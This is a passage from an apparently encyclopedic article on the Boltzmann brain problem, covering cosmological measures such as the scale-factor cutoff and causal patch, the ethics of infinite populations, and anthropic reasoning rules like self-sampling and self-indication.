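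In our vacuum, β is about e^(-3 × 10^69) for a one-kilogram brain. If the Higgs field makes the vacuum decay in about 10^877 years, κ is about e^(-2000), which is far larger than β, so fluctuation observers are a negligible minority. Under Page's count, the same decay would be far too slow to keep them a minority, because no new pockets form to supply more ordinary observers as the old vacuum expands.

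### The other vacua

Fluctuation observers in other vacua also count, so De Simone and colleagues tested the result on simple networks of vacua. In the simplest, a false vacuum F decays into I, a vacuum like ours, which decays into a final vacuum where nothing lives. If vacuum I decays faster than F, the ratio of brains to ordinary observers is β/κ, as before. If F decays faster, its volume shrinks relative to that of I, so few new pockets form compared with the space in old ones, and brains in the old pockets outnumber ordinary observers by an ever-growing factor. This growth stops if vacuum I can tunnel back up to F, but such jumps are so rare that the ratio usually remains enormous.

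A more realistic network includes a dominant vacuum, D, which decays more slowly than the others and fills nearly all the volume. A region of D occasionally jumps up to F, which then produces new pockets of I. This steady supply restores the ratio β/κ even if F decays faster than I.

However, D itself must produce hardly any brains. Ordinary observers everywhere depend on D's upward jumps, which happen about once per recurrence time. If brains can form in D at all, they should form much sooner than that. De Simone and colleagues consider it plausible that brains cannot form there, because a vacuum with such low energy would probably be almost perfectly supersymmetric and unable to support complex structures. *Properties of the scale factor measure*, an independent analysis that appeared at the same time, also requires the dominant vacuum to be free of brains.

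The result could fail if even one vacuum made Boltzmann brains faster than it decayed. String theory may allow 10^500 vacua, and the brains from that one could outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse. Under the scale-factor cutoff, brains would also outnumber ordinary observers if they formed at any rate above zero in a stable vacuum with zero energy, unless new inflating regions also formed there. Page's momentary brains would pose this problem because they do not need heat from a horizon. De Simone and colleagues concluded that Boltzmann brains do not rule out the scale-factor cutoff, but that the situation remains uncertain.

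Dust does not thin out inside a galaxy, so the clocks there almost stop, and a strict version of the measure would include the whole lifetime of any galaxy that forms before the cutoff. Averaging over larger regions avoids this problem, but there are several ways to average and no clear reason to prefer one. The choice has little effect on the ratio of brains to ordinary observers.

Every cutoff of this kind also has a stranger effect. Suppose physicists throughout the multiverse toss fair coins, announcing heads at once but tails only after cosmic distances have doubled. Volumes grow eightfold in that time, so seven-eighths of the tosses before the cutoff are too recent for tails to have been announced. However late we set the cutoff, we would count eight announcements of heads for each announcement of tails.

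Raphael Bousso and three colleagues concluded from such cases that time must really end at the cutoff. Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cutoff is only a mathematical device, like counting the first N whole numbers, and that time can continue forever. They accept that observed announcements would favour the shorter delay.

### The causal patch

Bousso and Ben Freivogel proposed counting only what one observer could exchange signals with. They imagine a single path through spacetime that passes from vacuum to vacuum, and count the events inside the causal patch around it. Averaging over the path's possible histories gives the expected number of each kind of observer. They justify restricting the count to one patch by analogy with black holes, arguing that quantum mechanics can describe one side of a horizon without the other.

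Ordinary observers appear in a patch of the universe soon after the big bang, so they outnumber Boltzmann brains if the vacuum usually decays before the first such brain forms. *Cycles in the Multiverse* (2011) explains that decay is essential because, without it, the patch could produce new ordinary observers only by tunnelling back up to inflation, and Boltzmann brains would accumulate before that happened.

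As with the scale-factor cutoff, each vacuum must therefore decay before it produces Boltzmann brains. The stricter condition on the dominant vacuum usually does not apply, because a path need not begin there. But the result now depends on where the path begins, which nobody knows. De Simone and colleagues find this dependence unattractive, because eternal inflation otherwise erases all trace of its starting point.

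Olum and colleagues point out that the causal patch also conflicts with observation, because it predicts a negative cosmological constant with overwhelming probability. Gott objects more basically that whether he could be one of the brains in a comoving volume does not depend on whether he could see them, even though nearly all of them form beyond any given observer's horizon.

| Way of counting | What to count | When ordinary observers win | Main difficulties |
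|---|---|---|---|
| Comoving volume | Everything in one region that grows with space | If the vacuum decays at Page's rate or faster | Gives no clear answer once inflation is eternal |
| Proper-time cutoff | Everything before a fixed time in seconds | They lose to fluctuations in very young universes | Predicts a much younger, hotter universe |
| Scale-factor cutoff | Everything before a fixed number of e-folds | If every vacuum decays before making brains, and the dominant one makes none | Favours events reported sooner; unclear inside galaxies |
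| Causal patch | Everything that can exchange signals with one observer | If every vacuum decays before making brains | Depends on the starting point; predicts a negative cosmological constant |

### Gott's argument from new inflating regions

Another approach is to compare the events that add observers to de Sitter space. A fluctuation adds one brain, while tunnelling can start a new inflating region that goes on to make infinitely many pocket universes full of ordinary observers. Alexander Vilenkin argued that ordinary observers therefore outnumber fluctuation-produced brains by an infinite factor, even if such tunnelling is much rarer than the fluctuations that produce brains.

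Gott agrees with the conclusion but sees a gap in the argument. The pocket universes will have de Sitter epochs of their own, with infinitely many more Boltzmann brains. Vilenkin left these out by counting only later observers who arise away from equilibrium, and Gott considers this exclusion unfair.

Gott holds that Boltzmann brains seen in the horizon's heat are not real. In his view, only brains made by tunnelling are real, and each needs its own tunnelling event. For each event, he then counts only the observers who arise without further tunnelling. If inflation ends because a field rolls downhill, a new inflating region produces all its pocket universes without further tunnelling, so it adds infinitely many ordinary observers and no real brains to the count.

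The result depends on this rule for assigning observers to events. A new inflating region also eventually leads to infinitely many brains formed by tunnelling, but Gott assigns those to later events. This is a choice of how to count, much as listing two odd numbers before each even one makes odd numbers appear twice as common. De Simone and colleagues also included new inflating regions, and under their cutoff brains could still outnumber ordinary observers.

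Gott also relied on data from 2007 that fitted a simple model in which the field rolls. Later measurements of the microwave background strongly disfavour that model, though not rolling fields in general. Gott accepts that the comparison becomes more complicated if inflation ends by tunnelling instead.

### What could justify a measure

De Simone and colleagues reject any measure under which ordinary observers are greatly outnumbered by those produced by fluctuations. This is a reasonable way to eliminate measures, but if we choose a measure because it makes us ordinary, we cannot then use it as evidence that we are ordinary.

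A measure needs support besides avoiding Boltzmann brains, and the scale-factor cutoff has a little. Its results do not depend on how the multiverse began. It also predicts a range for the cosmological constant that includes the observed value and excludes values more than about ten times larger or smaller, although a wrong measure could make the same prediction.

A way of counting observers should also be applied consistently. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) studies a model that produces three types of universe, and weights them by the volume that can support life. Cosmologists often argue that inflation is likely to occur because even a rare inflating region eventually takes over most of the volume. The paper points out that anyone who rejects this weighting for the three types must also give up that argument.

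The best way to justify a measure would be to derive it from more basic physics. *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012) argues that the measure has to come from quantum gravity, but nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity. Guth and Vanchurin wrote in 2011 that, as far as they knew, no one had the right answer, and Janssen still called the problem unsolved in 2026. According to *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011), strictly speaking, inflation cannot make testable predictions until someone solves it.

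The 2025 paper is more optimistic, noting that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. For Boltzmann brains, this is partly true. The scale-factor cutoff and the causal patch rest on different ideas, but both avoid a predominance of Boltzmann brains only if each vacuum decays before it produces them. If inflation is eternal and either measure is right, the argument that we are probably fluctuation observers requires at least one vacuum to survive long enough to produce Boltzmann brains, not just a long de Sitter epoch.

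### Adding up the value of infinitely many lives

Infinite totals also cause problems for anyone who judges actions by the total value of the resulting lives. If fluctuation observers have experiences that matter morally, some would be happy and others would suffer, so an eternal de Sitter epoch would contain infinite amounts of both good and bad.

Such a total has no definite value. If each good life counts as +1 and each bad life as −1, adding them alternately keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Adding two good lives before each bad one makes the sum grow forever.

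Even if every life were good, total value would still be infinite after saving a million people. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this problem "paralysis", because moral theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters what we do. The problem does not depend on fluctuation observers. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe appears to contain infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours.

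This is awkward for longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Its supporters appeal to the number of lives the future could contain, but if that number is infinite, the usual sums no longer favour any action. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) see reasonable prospects for extending those sums to infinite worlds.

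One way to compare outcomes is piece by piece. *Eternal futures and finite agency* describes Tarsney and Wilkinson's framework in terms of "value locations", such as people, that can exist in more than one outcome. We can subtract the value at each location in one outcome from the value at the same location in the other, then add up the differences. If an action helps a thousand people and changes nothing else, the differences are a thousand gains and infinitely many zeros, which have the same sum in any order. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that many such methods let us reason as if only the part of the universe we can predictably affect existed, provided that part is finite. Fluctuation lives would then not affect the comparison.

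If a causal patch is a closed quantum system, different states always stay different, so anything we do today could change which brains form in the distant future. We have no reason to expect these changes to be for the better or the worse. They still make it hard to compare two futures person by person, because the futures may contain different fluctuated people, with no obvious way to match them. Places and times would be easier to match.

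Comparing location by location can also conflict with treating everyone equally. Suppose two worlds each contain an infinite numbered row of people. In the first, everyone with an even number is happy, and in the second, only those whose number is a multiple of four are. The first world is better at some locations and worse at none. Yet both contain infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, so rearranging who is happy turns one into the other, and treating everyone equally implies that the two worlds are equally good.

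Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge unresolved problems in unlikely cases where an action has infinite predictable effects. Setting off vacuum decay might be such an action. The bubble would fill a region that could otherwise have produced infinitely many lives through fluctuations, so the difference between acting and not acting would be infinite. Bostrom warns that attempts to repair theories that add up value can lead to "fanaticism", in which a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite good.

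Another approach gives lives less weight the further in the future they occur. In a comoving volume, the number of fluctuation observers grows by a factor of e^3 every 17.5 billion years, so the weight of a life must shrink by more than about 1.7 parts in ten billion per year to keep their total weight finite. A rate of two parts in ten billion per year would be enough, and would reduce the value of a life a million years from now by only 0.02 percent. But it would multiply the value of a life ten trillion years from now, when red dwarfs will still be shining, by about e^(-2000). Tarsney and Wilkinson note that this kind of discounting gives longtermism much less support.

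Weights do not always keep the total finite, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows in the essay *On infinite ethics*. If the weight halves from each location to the next while the value doubles, every location contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. The total would be the same if everyone were a million times better off.

We could instead give fluctuation lives less weight, perhaps because most last only a moment and contain false memories. But a millionth of an infinite total is still infinite, so only a weight of exactly zero would remove them. That zero would have to apply even to people on planets formed by fluctuations, who might live long and full lives. Even then, if inflation is eternal, there would still be infinitely many ordinary lives.

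## What a majority of fluctuation observers would mean for our beliefs

Even if fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones by every reasonable measure, concluding that we are probably fluctuation observers requires premise 5, the assumption that we should reason as if we were typical of the observers who have our experiences. This assumption does not come from physics. Philosophers and cosmologists have proposed several versions of it, which lead to different conclusions about whether we are ordinary observers and whether our experience is evidence against a universe full of fluctuations.

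### Two universes and three rules

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from your reference class, the set of observers you might be for the purposes of the argument. A stronger version applies this to moments of experience instead of observers, so a person who lives for eighty years counts for far more than a brain that lasts a second. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* points out that the Boltzmann brain problem depends on including such brains in the reference class, and asks whether there is a good reason to include them.

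The choice of class can change the answer. Imagine two cosmologies that seem equally plausible before you consider your own experience. The short-lived one contains only 1,000 observers, all ordinary, and one of them has exactly your present experience, including your memories. The long-lived one has the same 1,000 ordinary observers, followed by 999,000 fluctuation observers. Nearly all of the fluctuation observers have disordered experiences, but 99 have experiences that match yours.

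Suppose first that the class includes everyone. In the short-lived universe, a random observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having your experience. In the long-lived one, 100 observers out of a million have it, or 1 in 10,000. Your experience is therefore 10 times as likely in the short-lived universe, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of the long-lived one falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. You are probably ordinary, because you probably live in a universe without fluctuation observers. In a similar calculation for a universe that lasts for the recurrence time, Carroll gets odds against it of about e^(10^122) to 1.

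Now suppose that the class includes only observers with exactly your experience. Everyone in the class has that experience in both universes, so having it is not evidence for either, and the probability of the long-lived universe stays at 50 percent. If you live in that universe, the chance that you are a fluctuation is 99 percent.

The self-indication assumption goes further and treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers. You reason as if you were chosen from all possible observers, not only the actual ones, so you multiply each theory's prior probability by the number of observers it predicts. The long-lived universe has 1,000 times as many observers, so odds of 10 to 1 against it become 100 to 1 in its favor. The probability that you are a fluctuation is then 98 percent. The narrower class gives the same result, because the long-lived universe also has 100 times as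 many observers with your experience.

Bostrom objects that the self-indication assumption would make us presumptuous. Suppose two theories fit every experiment equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many ordinary observers. A philosopher who accepted the assumption could declare that theory almost certainly true and tell physicists that further tests were unnecessary. Carroll finds this objection persuasive and gives the two cosmologies comparable priors.

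### Observers on Jupiter

Self-sampling can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) imagine a theory that predicts intelligent life in the atmosphere of Jupiter. In Carroll's version of the example, biologists give even odds that a trillion such beings exist. About 6.6 billion humans were alive in 2007. If you were a random intelligent being in the solar system, you would certainly be human if Jupiter were empty, but would have only a 0.65 percent chance of being human if it were inhabited. Just knowing that you are human would then lower the probability of life on Jupiter from 50 percent to 0.65 percent, without your looking at the planet.

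Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. The calculation would be right if someone had picked one being at random from the solar system and reported the result, but no one has done that. They add that although both of them are human, applying the factor twice would plainly be wrong. They recall that in 1698 Christiaan Huygens assumed the Earth was typical and inferred that other planets had inhabitants and something like water.

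In their view, a theory needs only to predict that someone has our data. They illustrate this with a universe that passes through 1,000 cycles, each either red or blue. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in another only ten are. If each cycle has a 50 percent chance of containing an observer, the probability that someone sees red is 99.9 percent even in the second theory, so seeing red is almost no evidence for the first. Seeing red would favour the all-red theory by 100 to 1 only if observers were so rare that the universe was unlikely to contain any.

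On this view, fluctuation observers with disordered experiences are irrelevant to whether a cosmology is true. But Hartle and Srednicki accept that fluctuation observers with our data must be included. Their argument therefore keeps the hypothesis of a long-lived universe from being refuted, but it doesn't establish which of the observers with our data we are.

### Replies in defence of typicality

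Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agrees that nobody selected us, but argues that we should calculate as if someone had. Suppose a theory predicts one observer who sees a first result and 999 who see a second. Both results certainly occur, so each has a probability of 1. But you can see only one of them, so your probabilities of seeing each one should add up to 1. If all the observers count equally, those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. Page compares this to the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics, in which every result of a measurement occurs in some branch, but a physicist can still use ordinary probabilities for the result she will see.

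Page's main reason for assuming typicality is that science could not otherwise test theories of a very large universe. In such a universe, nearly every possible observation occurs somewhere, so every theory of this kind would predict our data equally well. The theory that everything exists would then be hard to beat, since it is also very simple. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* adds that ordinary measurement already relies on typicality. When scientists compare a theory with a few data points, they assume those points are a fair sample of what they could have measured.

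A theory that makes us unusual can still be favored under Page's rule if it is simple enough. By contrast, a theory in which you are the only conscious being would make you perfectly typical, but it would have to be extremely complicated to predict your experiences and nobody else's.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that we can test our typicality in a few minutes, for instance by comparing ourselves with the rest of humanity. That comparison gives us good evidence that we are fairly typical humans, but much weaker evidence about beings on other worlds. It does not help us decide whether to include brains formed by fluctuations among the observers we compare ourselves with.

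According to *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), self-indication removes the absurd result about Jupiter. It gives the theory that Jupiter is inhabited a higher prior because that theory has more observers, and this exactly cancels the penalty for making humans rare. But the same correction favours a universe full of fluctuation observers.

| Rule | Probability of the long-lived universe | Probability that you are a fluctuation | Probability of life on Jupiter |
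|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling from all observers | 9% | 9% | 0.65% |
| Self-sampling from observers with your exact experience | 50% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Self-indication | 99% | 98% | 50% |

None of the three rules gives a satisfying answer in both cases. The only rule under which your experience is evidence against the long-lived universe also lets you dismiss life on Jupiter without looking for it.

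Testing a theory and finding your place within it may also need different classes of observers. Page's argument shows why the narrow class does not work for testing theories. But once you have accepted a theory, it is hard to see why observers whose experience differs from yours should affect which observer you think you are. Carroll favours Radford Neal's rule, which uses all of a person's data and then treats her as a random member of the group that shares it. This avoids the problem about Jupiter, since you know you do not live there, but does not solve the Boltzmann brain problem.

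In later work, Hartle and Srednicki proposed that a cosmology should come with its own probabilities for which observer we are. Someone could then accept the long-lived universe and assign a probability of zero to being a fluctuation. Carroll objects that this is like cheating, because it depends on whether an observer's memories are accurate, which the observer cannot check.

### A theory that undermines its own evidence

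Carroll therefore argues that these cosmologies are cognitively unstable, not that our experience refutes them. If we accept such a theory, we lose our reason for accepting it, because our evidence for it would probably be a product of chance.

If a theory predicts that most observers are fluctuations, this could mean that the theory is false, or only that nobody can rationally believe it. These are different claims. Suppose a woman alone in a hut suspects that leaking gas has ruined her judgement. If she is right, she can't trust the reasoning that made her suspicious, but the gas is still there. Similarly, a universe might be full of fluctuation observers even if none of its inhabitants could have good evidence that it is.

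To reject a cosmology, we need a reason to think it is false. Carroll accepts that a cognitively unstable theory could be true, but proposes setting its prior probability at or near zero, partly on pragmatic grounds. Cosmologists should then modify any such theory until the problem goes away. *Boltzmann Brains, Evil Demons, and Why It's Occasionally a Good Idea* (2017) calls it odd to draw specific conclusions about physics from a general worry about knowledge. The lifetime of the vacuum depends on things like the mass of the top quark, which have no obvious connection with whether we can trust our memories.

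The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) that the threat of instability is an illusion. The paper compares the problem to a case of unreliable vision, and a simple example of this kind shows why. Suppose that one bottle in a hundred contains a drug that makes people misread labels at random. You drink from a bottle, look at the label and seem to see the name of that drug. If you have taken the drug, you were equally likely to see any of a hundred names, so the chance of seeing that one was 1 in 100. If you have not, you must have misread the label as that particular name by accident, and the chance of that might be one in a million. The odds that you have taken the drug are then about 100 to 1.

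Your belief is stable even though it implies that your eyesight is unreliable and you can't trust what you read, because the calculation has already allowed for that. Similarly, the 9 percent probability of the long-lived universe already takes into account that most of its observers have worthless memories.

In 2023 the philosopher David Wallace used a Bayesian argument to explain why theories in which nearly all observers are fluctuations lose their support. Such a theory may predict the positions of galaxies perfectly, but astronomers know those positions only through records and memories. The theory also predicts that a typical observer's apparent records will be a jumble, so our orderly records count against it. This is a reason to think the theory is false that doesn't require a special prior against unwelcome conclusions. However, the argument works only if we compare ourselves with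 observers whose experiences differ from ours, and self-indication would cancel it.

Other philosophers accept the cosmology but deny that we should believe we belong to the majority. Some argue that a person who sees a table has better evidence than a brain that only seems to see one. This argument helps less against larger fluctuations, because a woman who fluctuated into existence in a furnished room would really see a table, and only her memories would be false.

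A more modest response is to treat the standard cosmological model as an approximation. Physicists already expect quantum field theory to fail at very short distances, so they need not trust its predictions for the next 10^(10^66) years just because it has succeeded so far. The Boltzmann brain problem would then show only that we need a deeper theory, which might not have the problem.

In *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, Avni accepts more of the original argument and concludes that it may be rational to believe your brain is probably one of the extraterrestrial ones. Avni also concludes that cosmologists should not change their methods in response.

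### What we may assume about the past

The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so they cannot by themselves explain why entropy was lower in the past. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) describes the standard explanation, the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a special state of very low entropy. The alternative is that today's order arose as a fluctuation. Which explanation looks more likely depends on what we take as given.

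Imagine ten gas molecules that switch at random between the two halves of a box, at a rate such that if all ten start on the left, an average of eight will be there an hour later. You look now and find eight on the left. If you know nothing else, your best estimate is that 7.3 were on the left half an hour ago and 6.8 an hour ago, so the gas has probably become more orderly. If you also know that all ten were on the left an hour ago, your estimate for half an hour ago is 8.9, and the gas has been spreading out as the second law predicts.

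*Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026) calls a history with both ends fixed a Boltzmann bridge. Entropy need not rise throughout such a history. If the ten molecules had started on the left a year ago, they would have reached equilibrium long before now, and their present order would again be a fluctuation. A low-entropy beginning explains present order only if there has been too little time to reach equilibrium, as in our universe.

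Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, contend that the case for being a Boltzmann brain takes too little as given, because it starts from only the laws of physics and our present data. The laws describe how things change, so nobody could discover them from data about a single moment. Physicists learned them from records of past experiments. If those records are reliable, entropy was lower in the past and we are not fluctuations. Otherwise, we have no reason to believe the laws the argument depends on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to convicting a man on one security video while hiding a second that clears him.

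Rovelli and Wolpert consider the objection that the laws may be true whether or not we know them, and reply that probabilities depend on what we have reason to believe. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that this reply is inadequate because knowing the laws should not hurt us, even if we learned them by divine inspiration. Someone who knew only the laws and the present would still face the problem without having relied on any records. Rovelli and Wolpert accept that we could be fluctuations, and claim only that the usual argument for this contradicts itself.

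In 2025 they and Jordan Scharnhorst made the role of these assumptions explicit. They treated the entropy of the universe as a random process that works the same way in both directions of time. The mathematics does not determine which moments we should take as given, so that choice is a separate assumption. To conclude that we are Boltzmann brains, we take only the present as given, while the usual argument for the second law takes only the beginning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* summarises their solution as using limited information about both the Big Bang and the present. It objects that we cannot observe the Big Bang directly, because everything we know about it comes from records that exist now.

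### Expecting order without counting observers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that the problem comes from our starting assumptions and would arise even without Boltzmann brains. If you assume that every possible sequence of ones and zeros is equally likely, seeing a hundred ones gives you no reason to expect another, because half the sequences that begin that way continue with a zero. Likewise, if you consider every possible sequence of observations equally likely, a lifetime of order gives you no reason to expect the next second to be orderly.

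Knowing the laws of physics does not solve this problem. The paper describes an observer who knows the state of a gigabyte of memory but considers every possible state of everything else equally likely. Whatever she measures, the entropy she assigns to the universe stays within a gigabyte of its value at heat death. Even at room temperature, that difference would yield only about 2 × 10^-11 joules of work, so she could never conclude that there was a Sun.

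The proposed remedy is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that favours regular patterns. It gives a sequence a probability roughly equal to the chance that a computer running a random program would print it. Each extra bit in a program halves that program's probability. A short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to be about as long as the list of results.

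The physicist Markus Müller applies this idea to fluctuation observers in *Realism about the external world*, a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. He represents everything about you at one moment as a string of bits and uses a version of Solomonoff induction to calculate the probability of the bits that come next. These probabilities do not depend on how many copies of you the universe contains. Müller concludes that you should expect ordinary life to continue, and that cosmologists can't rule out a theory by counting its Boltzmann brains.

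Chaotic futures vastly outnumber orderly ones, so we can expect an orderly future only if the chaotic ones are improbable in total, not just individually. A program that generates an orderly life and then noise needs extra instructions to specify when the noise begins. Specifying one point in a record of 10^16 bits takes about 53 bits, which makes all the chaotic futures together roughly 10^16 times less likely. This factor does not depend on the number of fluctuation observers.

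McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's outer layers might already show the effects of the chaos around it. A full description of the brain would then make its collapse predictable, much as a full description of an insect at the edge of a table might show that it is about to fall. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would have no part correlated with their surroundings, because correlations would make the fluctuation even rarer. McQueen also asks what the probabilities are probabilities of, if there is no lasting self that moves from one state to the next. The two agree that this needs more work, as does the question of how people should form expectations when they know only part of their own state.

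If a cosmology predicts that most observers are fluctuations, Carroll would change the cosmology, whereas the algorithmic approach changes how we form expectations. The approach is right that a universe without fluctuation observers would not by itself justify expecting the future to resemble the past, but the number of such observers could still matter. Suppose 100 observers share your experience and 99 of them are about to dissolve. If all 100 expect ordinary life to continue, 99 will be wrong. Müller avoids this difficulty by denying that you are any particular one of them. On this view, you are the pattern they share, and the external world is not fundamental. Anyone who thinks the 100 are separate people in a real universe needs another reason to ignore the count.

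Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, offered such a reason in 2010. A complete theory of what you see must specify where you are as well as what the universe is like, and shorter descriptions of a location get more weight. About 350 bits are enough to specify one cubic centimetre and one second in the history of the observable universe, but specifying a typical one-kilogram fluctuation brain would take about 4 × 10^69 bits. Even together, these brains would get almost no weight, because so few of the possible locations contain one. Under this rule, we are therefore ordinary observers. Carroll's charge of cheating applies less clearly here, since the rule does not depend on whether anyone's memories are true. But someone who considers all matching observers equally likely has no reason to accept the rule.

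### Whether continued order shows that we are ordinary

A simpler reply is that a fluctuation would have fallen apart by now. Carroll imagines a scientist who detects the microwave background with a radio telescope, waits a second and looks again. If the first signal had been a fluctuation, the radiation would almost certainly have disappeared, but it is still there.

The test would work for someone who could be sure that she had carried it out. If 100 observers share your experience, 99 of them fluctuations, and all of them try the test, then a second later the fluctuations have dissolved and only the ordinary observer is left. But the test has the same flaw as Gott's count to ten, because fluctuations can also produce the memory of passing it. In a long enough de Sitter epoch, nearly everyone who remembers passing the test never took it. Repeating the test does not help, because the memory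 of a thousand successes is also a present brain state that a fluctuation can produce.

Even a momentary observer could seem to remember that its experience had always been orderly. It would only need to be in the same state as someone with an orderly past, even if it had not existed a second earlier.

Order does count as evidence in another way, which does not depend on waiting. Since most fluctuation observers would have disordered experiences, a single coherent experience counts against a theory in which such observers dominate. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* points out that more detail strengthens this evidence, because even among the few fluctuation observers who seemed to remember galaxies, hardly any would remember them clustering as ours do. If we treat ourselves as a random sample from all observers, this is a good reason to doubt that the universe is full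 of fluctuation observers. But if it is full of them, our orderly experience does not show that we are among the exceptions.
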